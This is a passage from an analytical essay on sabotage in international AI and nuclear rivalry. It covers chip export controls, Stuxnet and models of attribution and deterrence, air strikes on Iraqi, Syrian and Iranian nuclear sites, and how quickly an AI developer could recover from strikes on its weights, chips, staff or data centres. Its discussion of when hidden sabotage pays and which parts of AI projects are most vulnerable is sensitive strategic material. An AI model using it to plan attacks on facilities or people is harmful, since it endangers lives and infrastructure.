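European law is somewhat more open to such claims, but a refusal to supply is generally illegal only if the supplier is dominant, the input is indispensable, the refusal would eliminate effective competition, and the supplier has no objective justification. Europe also has rules that help cloud customers change providers. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) pointed out that these rules don't protect a customer whose supplier drops it. Nobody has yet ruled on whether paid access to an AI model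 counts as a cloud service under them.

### Chip export controls

A state can interrupt a rival's supply by force, as in the 2026 attacks on Gulf data centres, or through licensing rules. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its stated aim was to keep the technology out of Chinese weapons programmes and mass surveillance. Another explanation is that Washington wanted to slow China's AI industry as a whole, and American officials were fairly open about this aim. Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

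The early controls closely resembled supplier sabotage, except that the supplier did not want to degrade the product. To comply with the limits, Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, made the H800, a version for China with slower links between chips. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers have described designing the model around the slower links. The United States restricted the H800 too in October 2023. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

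This is decent evidence that the controls raised costs, although Liang may have had reasons to complain loudly. It is much weaker evidence that they widened the American lead. DeepSeek's success doesn't show that the controls failed either, because a rival with higher costs is expected to stay in the market and produce less. Measuring the effect requires an estimate of how much computing capacity Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, which nobody can observe directly. Smuggling and the rental of chips in data centres outside China complicate that estimate. The Standard reported on 2 December 2026 that Nvidia faced a new push in Congress to curb China's access to AI chips, so four years on, some American lawmakers still thought that China was getting too many.

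In the share contest, when two competitors value the prize equally, each one's chance of winning is the other's unit cost divided by the sum of both unit costs. If controls double the price one side pays for computing capacity, its chance falls from a half to a third. A 15% increase, like the rival's in the two-firm example, lowers it only to about 47%. Controls that make chips only somewhat more expensive would therefore do little, and the result depends heavily on what the rival can buy instead.

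China's main alternative is domestic chips, particularly Huawei's. When a customer switches, Nvidia loses the profit on all of that customer's later purchases, and the customer helps pay for Huawei's next design, so the extra cost of using domestic chips could shrink over time. Nvidia's profit on each chip is far too high for a cut-off to be worthwhile in the second row of the supplier table. The controls therefore make more sense as an attempt to gain a military advantage or win an AI race than as a way to help American companies sell more.

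It is harder to tell whether US limits on chip sales to China are meant to restrict its weapons or slow its whole industry. With companies, one can ask whether the supplier would have treated a customer that was not a competitor the same way. This question is little help with states, because a country that was not a rival would not be a military threat either. A better test is whether the United States would sell to a Chinese hospital or university if inspectors could reliably confirm how it used the chips. A government worried only about weapons should agree, while one trying to slow the whole industry should still refuse. In practice, a chip's uses are hard to inspect and civilian research can help the military, so a refusal would not prove that the security reason was false.

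American policy since then has made the motive less clear. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, which is more powerful than the chips it had designed for China, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. Such a charge raises the rival's costs and brings in money, but it fits poorly with the claim that these sales endanger national security. Defenders could answer that the policy still preserved an American lead because Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits.

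Competition law offers China no remedy, because it governs companies rather than governments. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organization could not judge matters of national security. China has also imposed its own export controls, on gallium and germanium in 2023 and on rare earths in 2025, all of which electronics makers need. If the two sides raised each other's costs equally, the odds would return to even, as they do when two equal lobbyists sabotage each other.

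## Stuxnet: hidden sabotage, detection and attribution

In 2009 and 2010 a computer worm now called Stuxnet damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. For about a year the plant's engineers did not know that a foreign power was attacking them, whereas a company that loses a supplier or a country that can no longer buy chips knows who is responsible. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built the worm, though neither government has officially admitted it.

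### What the worm did at Natanz

Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the form of uranium used in reactor fuel and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* dates the worm's release to June 2009. International inspectors counted a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges that November, and by February 2010 Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of use, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred that the machines had broken and suggested Stuxnet as a cause because so many had failed so quickly.

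By some estimates, Iran's enrichment plant could expect to lose up to a tenth of its centrifuges in a normal year, so losing one in nine within a few months was alarming but did not prove an attack. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or domestic saboteurs. Security researchers in Europe exposed Stuxnet in the summer of 2010, after it had spread to computers around the world.

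Nobody has settled how much time Iran lost. Internal estimates by the Obama administration put the setback at 18 months to two years, according to a report by the journalist David Sanger that the blog emptywheel quotes. Albright's research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, concluded in a February 2011 update quoted by Iran Times that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 without delaying the build-up of low-enriched uranium. But the group added that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. With 9,000 in place, 1,000 lost to ordinary wear and 1,000 lost to the worm, Iran would have materials for only 1,000 to 4,000 more.

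Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage circumstantial and argued that the worm may have been a net benefit to Iran. One reason is that it revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013). Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. The worm therefore did not cause a lasting halt in enrichment, but the stock might have grown faster without it.

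The people estimating the delay also had reasons to prefer a long or short one. Meir Dagan, the departing head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, said in early 2011 that Iran could not have a bomb before 2015. Prime Minister Netanyahu, who wanted to keep up the pressure on Iran, dismissed this as one estimate among several, and Dagan soon changed the date to 2014, Jewish Journal reported. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2011) called the claim that cyberattacks had set Iran back by years "a pleasant self-deception". The evidence supports a delay of some months in adding centrifuges much better than a delay of years in reaching a bomb.

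### When hidden sabotage pays

A saboteur that might be caught gains from an attack if

gain in chance of winning × prize > direct cost + chance of being caught × penalty

A saboteur is caught when the victim notices the attack and identifies the right culprit. Economists have studied the same trade-off for cheating in contests, such as doping. In *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (Wu and Bayer, 2025), two teams compete in a share contest, and cheating multiplies the effect of a team's effort. Inspectors catch a cheat with a fixed probability and impose a fine. The results carry over to sabotage because, with only two contestants, halving the rival's output changes the odds exactly as doubling one's own does.

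In a contest between two equal competitors for a prize of 100, leaving out the managers whom Wu and Bayer add to each team, each side spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25 if there is no sabotage. If one side halves the other's output, its chance of winning rises from a half to two thirds, which adds 16.7 to its expected winnings. Both sides also spend less when the contest is uneven, about 22.2 each, which saves the saboteur another 2.8. In the model, both sides see the change in the odds before they choose their effort. That roughly fits Natanz, where the engineers could see their machines failing without knowing why.

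The total gain is 19.4. If the operation costs 4.4, the saboteur's net gain is 15 when it is never caught, so only an expected penalty of at least 15 will deter it.

| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 |
| 25% | 60 |
| 15% | 100 |
| 5% | 300 |
| 1% | 1,500 |

A large penalty can therefore make up for a small chance of detection, but only if the victim can impose it. Wu and Bayer assume a fine smaller than the prize, and under that limit no penalty deters this saboteur when the chance of being caught is 15% or less. With a prize of 1,000 and the other figures unchanged, the saboteur gains 190 after costs, so a penalty of 100 would not deter it even if it were always caught.

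Winning may also protect the saboteur, because a state that gained a decisive military advantage from AI might have little to fear from its victim. If the victim can punish only a saboteur that loses, and the saboteur loses a third of the time, every penalty in the table has to be three times as large.

The gain from sabotage also depends on whether the rival is already sabotaging. If it is, sabotaging in return gains only 13.9 before costs, because it restores even odds. An expected penalty of 12 would then deter the second saboteur but not the first, and either side could be the first. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* notes more generally that such contests may have several equilibria, and that giving the prize to whoever performed best without cheating reduces the problem. However, nobody can transfer a lead in AI from one state to another the way a sports federation can reassign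 a medal.

Inspectors can deter more cheating with the same number of checks by timing them well. According to Wu and Bayer's summary, *Cheating in contests* (Gilpatric, 2011) finds that checking both contestants or neither deters cheating better than checking each separately at random. One reason is that separate checks sometimes catch only one cheat, which lets the other win. Suppose both contestants have cheated, each has a 20% chance of being checked, and anyone caught is disqualified. Each then wins 48% of the time with separate checks, but 40% with joint checks. *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* (2010) finds that the leader has more reason to cheat when checks are rare, and the trailing competitor when they are frequent. Hidden sabotage between states is hard to detect, so watching only the countries that are behind would be a mistake.

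Penalties may also fall on the wrong people, since a government can sometimes charge the hackers who carried out an operation but not the officials who ordered it. Wu and Bayer study the equivalent problem with athletes and their managers. In their laboratory experiment, moving part of the fine to the manager reduced cheating when fines were high. When fines were low, it did not increase cheating, although their theory predicted that it would.

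### How one attacker hides behind another

Baliga and colleagues show that the chance of being caught depends partly on how often other countries attack, although it is fixed in the table.

Their model has one defender and several possible attackers, and at most one attacker gets an opportunity at a time. The defender sees only evidence that can be misleading, so it can make three kinds of error. It can miss a real attack, as Iran did. It can blame the wrong party, as the US Defense Department did in 1998 when it first attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. It can also see an attack where there was none, as the Democratic National Committee did in 2018 when it reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database. The activity turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

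The defender combines the evidence with what it knows about each suspect's habits. Suppose that the defender gains 1 from retaliating, whoever it hits, but also loses 4 if the target is innocent. It then gains on average only if it is more than 75% sure that it has the right country.

Each attacker then compares its benefit from attacking with the increase in its risk of retaliation. A country that faces a 10% risk if it does nothing and a 30% risk if it attacks adds only 20 percentage points by attacking. False accusations therefore weaken deterrence, because a country that expects blame anyway has less reason to hold back.

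Suppose two suspects, A and B, attack equally often, and the evidence points to the true culprit four times out of five. When it points to B, the defender is 80% sure that B is guilty and retaliates. If A starts attacking three times as often, more of the evidence that points to B comes from A's attacks, so the defender is only 57% sure and no longer retaliates. B can then attack more freely, although neither B nor the accuracy of the evidence has changed. Baliga and colleagues describe this effect as one attacker's aggression emboldening the others.

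If B also triples its attacks, evidence pointing to B is 80% reliable again, because suspicion depends on how often each country attacks relative to the others. This prevents an endless spiral, and Baliga and colleagues use it to prove that their model has only one equilibrium.

A defender that concentrates on its most aggressive enemies can therefore make things worse. Alexander Wolitzky, who helped develop the model, told MIT News that always retaliating against Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity. Attackers can also imitate a country with a bad reputation. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In an extension of the model, attackers prefer to imitate countries that attack often and whose attacks are easy to trace.

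### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues give an invented example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. It then improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack, but a third of them now appear to come from Saudi Arabia.

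| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | 1 in 3 | None |
| Saudi attacks that Iran misses | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| Chance that a Saudi-looking attack is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Iran retaliates | After every attack it detects | Never |
| Israel attacks | 80% of opportunities | 100% |
| Saudi Arabia attacks | 50% of opportunities | 100% |

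Once some Israeli attacks look Saudi, Iran can no longer be sure enough of who attacked to punish Saudi Arabia, which starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, so Iran also becomes less sure who is behind apparently Israeli attacks and stops punishing Israel.

Deterrence can also weaken when a defender learns to recognise one attacker with certainty. In another example, American investigators discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but they find it in only a quarter of its attacks. When they see a suspicious intrusion without the code, they now consider a false alarm more likely, so they retaliate less often. As a result, North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter. Both examples require attackers to know how good the defender's detection is, since an improvement that attackers don't know about can only help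 the defender.

In this model, reducing false alarms always helps the defender, and so does detecting more attacks whose culprits the defender can identify correctly. If Stuxnet had carried some feature unique to American operations, better detection of it would have strengthened Iran's deterrence against every possible attacker.

Large penalties are also harder to justify in the model. If a harsher response brings the defender a benefit of 2 but a loss of 40 when it hits an innocent country, the defender needs to be 95% sure before using it. A heavier weapon still improves deterrence, because the defender can keep the lighter one for weaker evidence. Adding a lighter weapon can weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it where it would otherwise have hit harder. The defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance, and the best policy may include retaliating less when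 the evidence is especially ambiguous.

Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers do not care whether anyone else attacks. In an AI race, trailing countries can free-ride on one another's attacks on the leader, so some may attack less than the model predicts, even if the leader might blame a more aggressive rival for their attacks.

### When players learn who attacked them

*Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004) tested what happens when victims know who attacked them. Students played a share contest in fixed groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, players first chose whether to raise each rival's cost of effort, at a small cost to themselves, and then chose their own effort. Some groups mixed strong players, whose effort cost less, with weak ones. Half the groups saw only how much sabotage each player had suffered, while the other half also learned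 who had done it.

If players cared only about money, they would always have sabotaged both rivals. They sabotaged much less often, and the table shows the share of opportunities they took.

| Group | Saboteurs hidden | Saboteurs revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal players | 48% | 54% |
| Two strong, one weak | 55% | 40% |
| One strong, two weak | 63% | 53% |

Revealing the saboteurs' identities reduced sabotage in both kinds of mixed group but not among equal players. In every kind of group, players were more likely to attack someone who had attacked them in the previous round. Knowing who was responsible also made retaliation more precise. In groups with two strong players, a strong player who had been sabotaged by one rival attacked both rivals 46% of the time when it did not know which one was responsible, and 21% of the time when it did.

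The evidence is modest, because each condition had only ten groups and the fall seen in groups with two weak players was only weakly significant. The experiment also does not test mistaken attribution, because the computer always named the right person. It supports the idea that attribution limits the spread of retaliation to bystanders, but gives less support to the hope that attribution alone will stop sabotage between equally strong rivals, who kept attacking each other.

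### Accidents and attacks in AI projects

Training a large AI system takes thousands of processors and weeks or months of work, and training runs often fail because of faulty equipment or programming errors. Suppose that one run in five fails by accident, that a rival sabotages one run in fifty, and that the sabotage always works. About one failure in eleven is then due to sabotage. If investigators recognise 80% of sabotage but also mistake 5% of accidents for it, their findings of sabotage are right 62% of the time. If they then name the right culprit in four out of five real cases, their accusations are right about half the time.

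If rivals instead sabotage one run in ten, a finding of sabotage from the same investigation is right 90% of the time. A government that overestimates its rivals' aggression will therefore be too ready to treat an accident as an attack, even if its investigators do their work properly. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when governments expect attacks and have little time to check.

Sabotage can do damage without stopping a training run. If it only made the resulting system worse, the developers might blame their own design and spend months changing it, much as the engineers at Natanz looked for faulty parts. ByteDance had full access to its own computers, yet the two sides still disagree about how long its intern's interference lasted. A government investigating a foreign rival would usually have less evidence.

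AI systems may also make hidden sabotage easier. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* that cyberattacks have had limited strategic effect because people could prepare only so many at once and victims recovered quickly. They cite tests in which AI systems find and exploit weaknesses with growing independence, and they expect attacks to come faster than victims can repair the damage. This would lower the direct cost and increase the gain in the calculation above. It could also make attribution harder by increasing the number of capable suspects. The tests are better evidence of hacking skill than of the ability to do lasting damage to a well-defended project, and two of the paper's five authors work for a company that builds AI hacking tools.

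Hidden sabotage can delay a rival's program, but it cannot warn anyone, because a victim that blames its own engineers has no reason to think a rival is willing to attack again. An air strike, like those on Iran's nuclear sites, leaves little doubt about what happened. Revealing the sabotage also has a drawback, because the victim can then find and fix the weakness. Bahrami and colleagues quote the view that cyber operations are "better used than threatened" for this reason. Iran's enrichment continued after Stuxnet became public, and Barzashka thinks the discovery helped the enrichment effort.

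A government can still advertise that it is able to retaliate without revealing how. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that sends such signals but cannot always identify its attackers, and finds that the signals deter attacks in some equilibria. This may work for a country protecting its own AI projects. A country trying to stop a rival's project has to show that it can reach that project, most easily by carrying out an attack that the rival can trace. In the earlier example, an attack that the victim is certain to trace exposes the saboteur to the whole penalty instead of a small fraction of it.

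## Strikes on nuclear programmes: how much time sabotage buys

Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and since June 2025 Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's uranium enrichment sites. These kinetic (physical) attacks did far more damage than Stuxnet, and the aircraft hit their main targets in all three countries. Yet estimates of the delay they caused range from a few months to decades, and some researchers think the raid on Iraq did more to encourage an Iraqi bomb than to prevent one.

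### Iraq's Osirak reactor

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, known as Osirak. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. As Reiter (2005) recounts in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, Israel tried covert sabotage first. In April 1979 its agents damaged the reactor's cores with explosives at a factory near Toulouse. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before Iraq had started it up.

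Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. Whether that is plausible depends partly on how fast the reactor could have made plutonium. Even the most advanced bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of it, and the table shows how long the reactor would have taken to make that much if Iraq had evaded every inspection.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
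|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq's own scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| The CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make a single bomb. Iraq would also have had to hide the work. Reiter reports that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. France supplied the fuel and could have cut off the supply. Critics answered that Iraq could lock the inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. But some French technicians stayed on site even then, and inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

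After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from building nuclear weapons, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was gone while the secret work continued. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Albright, a former inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. The 1991 Gulf War interrupted the programme.

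Tamsett cites Iraq's lack of a bomb by 1991 as evidence that the Osirak raid worked, and argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a harder technical route. Reiter replies that Iraq would have been held up whichever fuel it used, because it had not yet solved several problems of bomb design, such as how to shape the explosives. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, agrees with part of each argument. Using new Iraqi sources, she finds that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower route but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before.

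Reiter disagrees about what existed before the raid, reporting that in December 1979 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to build a weapon. The growth of the programme is well established, but it is harder to show that the raid caused it. The war with Iran, which began in September 1980, would have made a bomb more attractive anyway. The best evidence for a backlash is that three months after the raid, Saddam brought the country's leading nuclear physicist, a political prisoner since 1979, back to work and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel.

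### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American officials later identified it as a nuclear reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site.

There is no widely accepted estimate of how many years the 2007 strike delayed Syria's nuclear programme, because the programme does not appear to have resumed. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the Osirak raid and was head of Israeli military intelligence in 2007, later wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* objects that this ignores Iraq's nuclear work between 1981 and 1991, but that objection does not affect the claim about Syria.

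Syria had few ways to recover. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, point out that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place and depended heavily on foreign suppliers. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak raid, and Syria would have needed another supplier willing to take the risk North Korea had taken. But the Syrian civil war began in 2011, and a government fighting for survival was unlikely to build a reactor anyway. Only the first few years of delay can therefore be clearly attributed to the strike.

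### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. Nine days later, American B-2 bombers hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and submarines fired missiles at a nuclear complex in Isfahan (Weiss 2026, *B-2 pilots reveal how Israeli strikes cleared path for US attack*). The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be in operation.

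American estimates of the damage diverged within days. The table combines the estimates Croucher (2026) collected in *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt* with a later assessment from Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, which cites anonymous sources.

| Source | Date | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked | June 2025 | Delay of a few months |
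| Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | June 2025 | Delay of years |
| President Trump | June 2025 | Delay of decades |
| Pentagon spokesman | July 2025 | Delay of one to two years |
| US intelligence agencies | May 2026 | 9 to 12 months from a bomb, against 3 to 6 before the strikes |

The estimates differ partly because some measure the time needed to rebuild an enrichment industry and others the time needed to make one bomb. Rebuilding the industry could take years, while making one bomb from uranium that is already highly enriched takes much less equipment. Albright told an American magazine that the centrifuge programme "as it was, no longer exists". The intelligence agencies can accept that and still put the delay at only about six months, because they are estimating the time to one bomb and Iran probably still has its uranium.

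Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% that weapons need. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy equipment. Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan.

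The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026. After two months of war, the intelligence estimate had not changed. American forces had aimed mostly at conventional military targets, and Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, thought the uranium was probably too deep for American bombs to reach. The estimate may understate the delay, since Israel has also killed leading Iranian scientists. Albright said of this that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed".

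Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. A deal in September 2025 restored some inspections, but Iran stopped carrying it out after the UN reimposed sanctions that month, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. A year later the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. American analysts also expected the strikes to leave Iran's negotiating position unchanged, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

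The attacks also left the attackers knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily before June 2025. In November 2026 they still could not locate the highly enriched uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material, The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

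The evidence on rebuilding is mixed. The 2025 strikes did not touch Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz, and Croucher reports that Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there afterwards. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. But satellite images cannot show whether the tunnels hold centrifuges, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026), and Trump said on 26 November that the United States had seen no real activity there. The transitionprotocol newsletter *The Mountain May Be Empty. The Uranium Is Missing* reported that the agency's head told the Security Council in October that it had identified no repairs or reconstruction. These observations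 would fit either a stalled programme or a well-hidden one.

### What the longer record supports

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011), the broadest study of such strikes, covers 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because aircraft often missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The successful strikes came well before the target was close to a bomb, when international law gives the attacker the least justification.

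Their peacetime finding rests on very few cases. In 2012 they counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria, and one of those is the disputed case described above. They predicted that attacking Iran was unlikely to work, because its sites were scattered, some were probably secret, and its own scientists could rebuild quickly. The surviving uranium and the unlocated plant support the first two reasons. As far as is publicly known, the quick rebuilding has not yet happened.

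The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that is just starting may decide that rebuilding costs too much. One that already has the technology can rebuild sooner, and its officials and scientists have a career interest in continuing. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to support a much stronger claim.

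### A race with milestones

Suppose a programme needs ten stages to build a bomb, each taking one unit of time, and has completed six. It will finish in 4 units. A strike then undoes three stages. If the staff survive and remember how they did the work, they might rebuild those stages twice as fast, in 1.5 units. The programme would then finish in 5.5 units instead of 4, a delay of 1.5 units, which is half the time the destroyed work originally took.

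Now suppose the strike also persuades the government to spend more, so that the four remaining stages go twice as fast too. Rebuilding takes 1.5 and the remaining stages take 2, so the programme finishes in 3.5, sooner than it would have without the strike. If the extra money also halved the rebuilding time, the programme would finish in 2.75.

More generally, let D be the time needed to rebuild, R the number of new stages left, and a the factor by which the target speeds up its work on those new stages. The programme then finishes after

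D + R/a

and the strike backfires if a is greater than R/(R − D). The table keeps D at 1.5 and varies the timing of the strike.

| Stages done before the strike | Finish without a strike | Finish after a strike, same pace | Speed-up needed to finish earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8.5 | 1.27 times |
| 6 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.6 times |
| 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 times |
| 9 | 1 | 2.5 | Impossible |

An early strike is easier to overcome in the model, because the target has more stages left in which to make up time. Kreps and Fuhrmann, however, found that early strikes work best. The two results can be reconciled if beginners rebuild more slowly. A country that relied on foreign engineers may take as long to rebuild as it took the first time, which raises D to 3 and the speed-up it needs at three stages from 1.27 to 1.75 times. If no supplier will come back, as seems to have happened to Syria, D has no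 limit.

The formula also assumes that the target was already trying to build a bomb. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981, the raid had no programme to delay and could only prompt Iraq to start one. The same worry applies to Iran. According to American intelligence and the inspectors, it stopped developing a warhead in 2003, although Israel doubts that it stopped completely. Even a very damaging strike can bring a bomb closer if it persuades the government to build one.

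A nuclear programme does not speed up in proportion to its spending. After the 1981 Osirak raid, Iraq had about 17 times as many scientists and spent 25 times as much, but it still had no bomb ten years later. New staff need training, and a secret programme cannot buy parts openly. A government could therefore commit far more to its programme after a strike and still finish later than it would have without one.

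### What AI developers could rebuild quickly

An AI programme's most valuable product is its model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained system. They are computer files, even easier to move than Iran's uranium cylinders, and a copy stored elsewhere would survive a strike on one building. A strike can destroy hardware, which takes time to replace. The replacement times below are rough, and assume that the developer has money and can find willing sellers.

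| What the strike destroys | How the developer recovers | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with a copy elsewhere | Load the copy onto other chips | Hours or days |
| Weights, with no copy | Train the system again | Weeks or months, once it has chips |
| Code and records of methods | Use copies and the staff's memory | Days or weeks |
| Key staff | Hire and train others | Months or years |
| Chips | Rent spare ones, or order new ones | Days if any are for rent, otherwise months or longer |
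| Buildings and cooling | Move or rebuild | Months to two years |
| Power connection and large transformers | Order replacements | Often a year or more |

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists questions that still need research, including how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI ability. Chips are probably the hardest to replace for a country under export controls. Knowledge usually survives sabotage, but relatively few people have run the largest training projects, so an attacker could destroy that knowledge by killing them, as Albright thinks Israel did in Iran.

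A strike on a data centre slows future progress more than it erases past progress. Developers regularly save their work during a training run, and those who store copies elsewhere lose only the work done since the last save. Suppose a developer has five equal data centres and loses one for a year. If progress is proportional to computing power, it loses a fifth of a year's progress, or 2.4 months. If progress grows only with the square root of computing power, it loses about 1.3 months. A developer that also sells AI services could lose less by moving chips from customers to research, though it would give up revenue. Only a developer with all its chips in one place would lose the full year, and Syria was similarly exposed because it had a single reactor.

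Leading American companies may have little room to speed up after a strike, because they already buy nearly all the chips they can get. Governments could still speed them up by taking over projects or giving them first claim on chips and electricity. A strike on China may be more likely to start a race that was not already under way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American strike on its data centres might push it to start, as Braut-Hegghammer argues the Osirak raid pushed Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons in earnest.

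### Repeated strikes

If one strike delays a programme too little, an attacker can strike again. The next table covers the earlier programme with six stages done, on the assumption that every strike undoes three stages, the rebuilding time is 1.5, and the target never changes its pace.

| Strikes | Programme finishes after | Total delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| One | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| One every 3 units of time | 8.5 | 4.5 |
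| One every 2 | 16 | 12 |
| One every 1.5 | Never | No limit |

The delay grows much faster than the frequency of the strikes, and a target that spends all its time rebuilding makes no progress. But keeping it in that position requires the attacker to find the rebuilt stages every time. Soviet intelligence taught Iraq to disguise and disperse its facilities after 1981, and Iran has shut the inspectors out. If hiding cuts the damage from later strikes to one stage, each strike delays the programme by only 0.5 units of time, and striking every 1.5 units no longer stops it.

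The losses from repeated strikes can also grow. The Pentagon counts 23 American service members killed in the war that began in February 2026, and Iran has choked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. Yet the first two months of the war did not lengthen the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb. This is partly because the United States chose other targets, so it is weaker evidence against repeated strikes on nuclear sites than it looks.

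Data centres might be easier to hit repeatedly, because they need a great deal of power and cooling and are hard to bury. But a developer could spread its work over many smaller sites, and an attacker would have to know which ones mattered.

### Why short leads make delays valuable

In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. The estimate compares public models, so it may miss unreleased ones, and the gap could have changed since. The leading American companies are closer together and often overtake one another within months.

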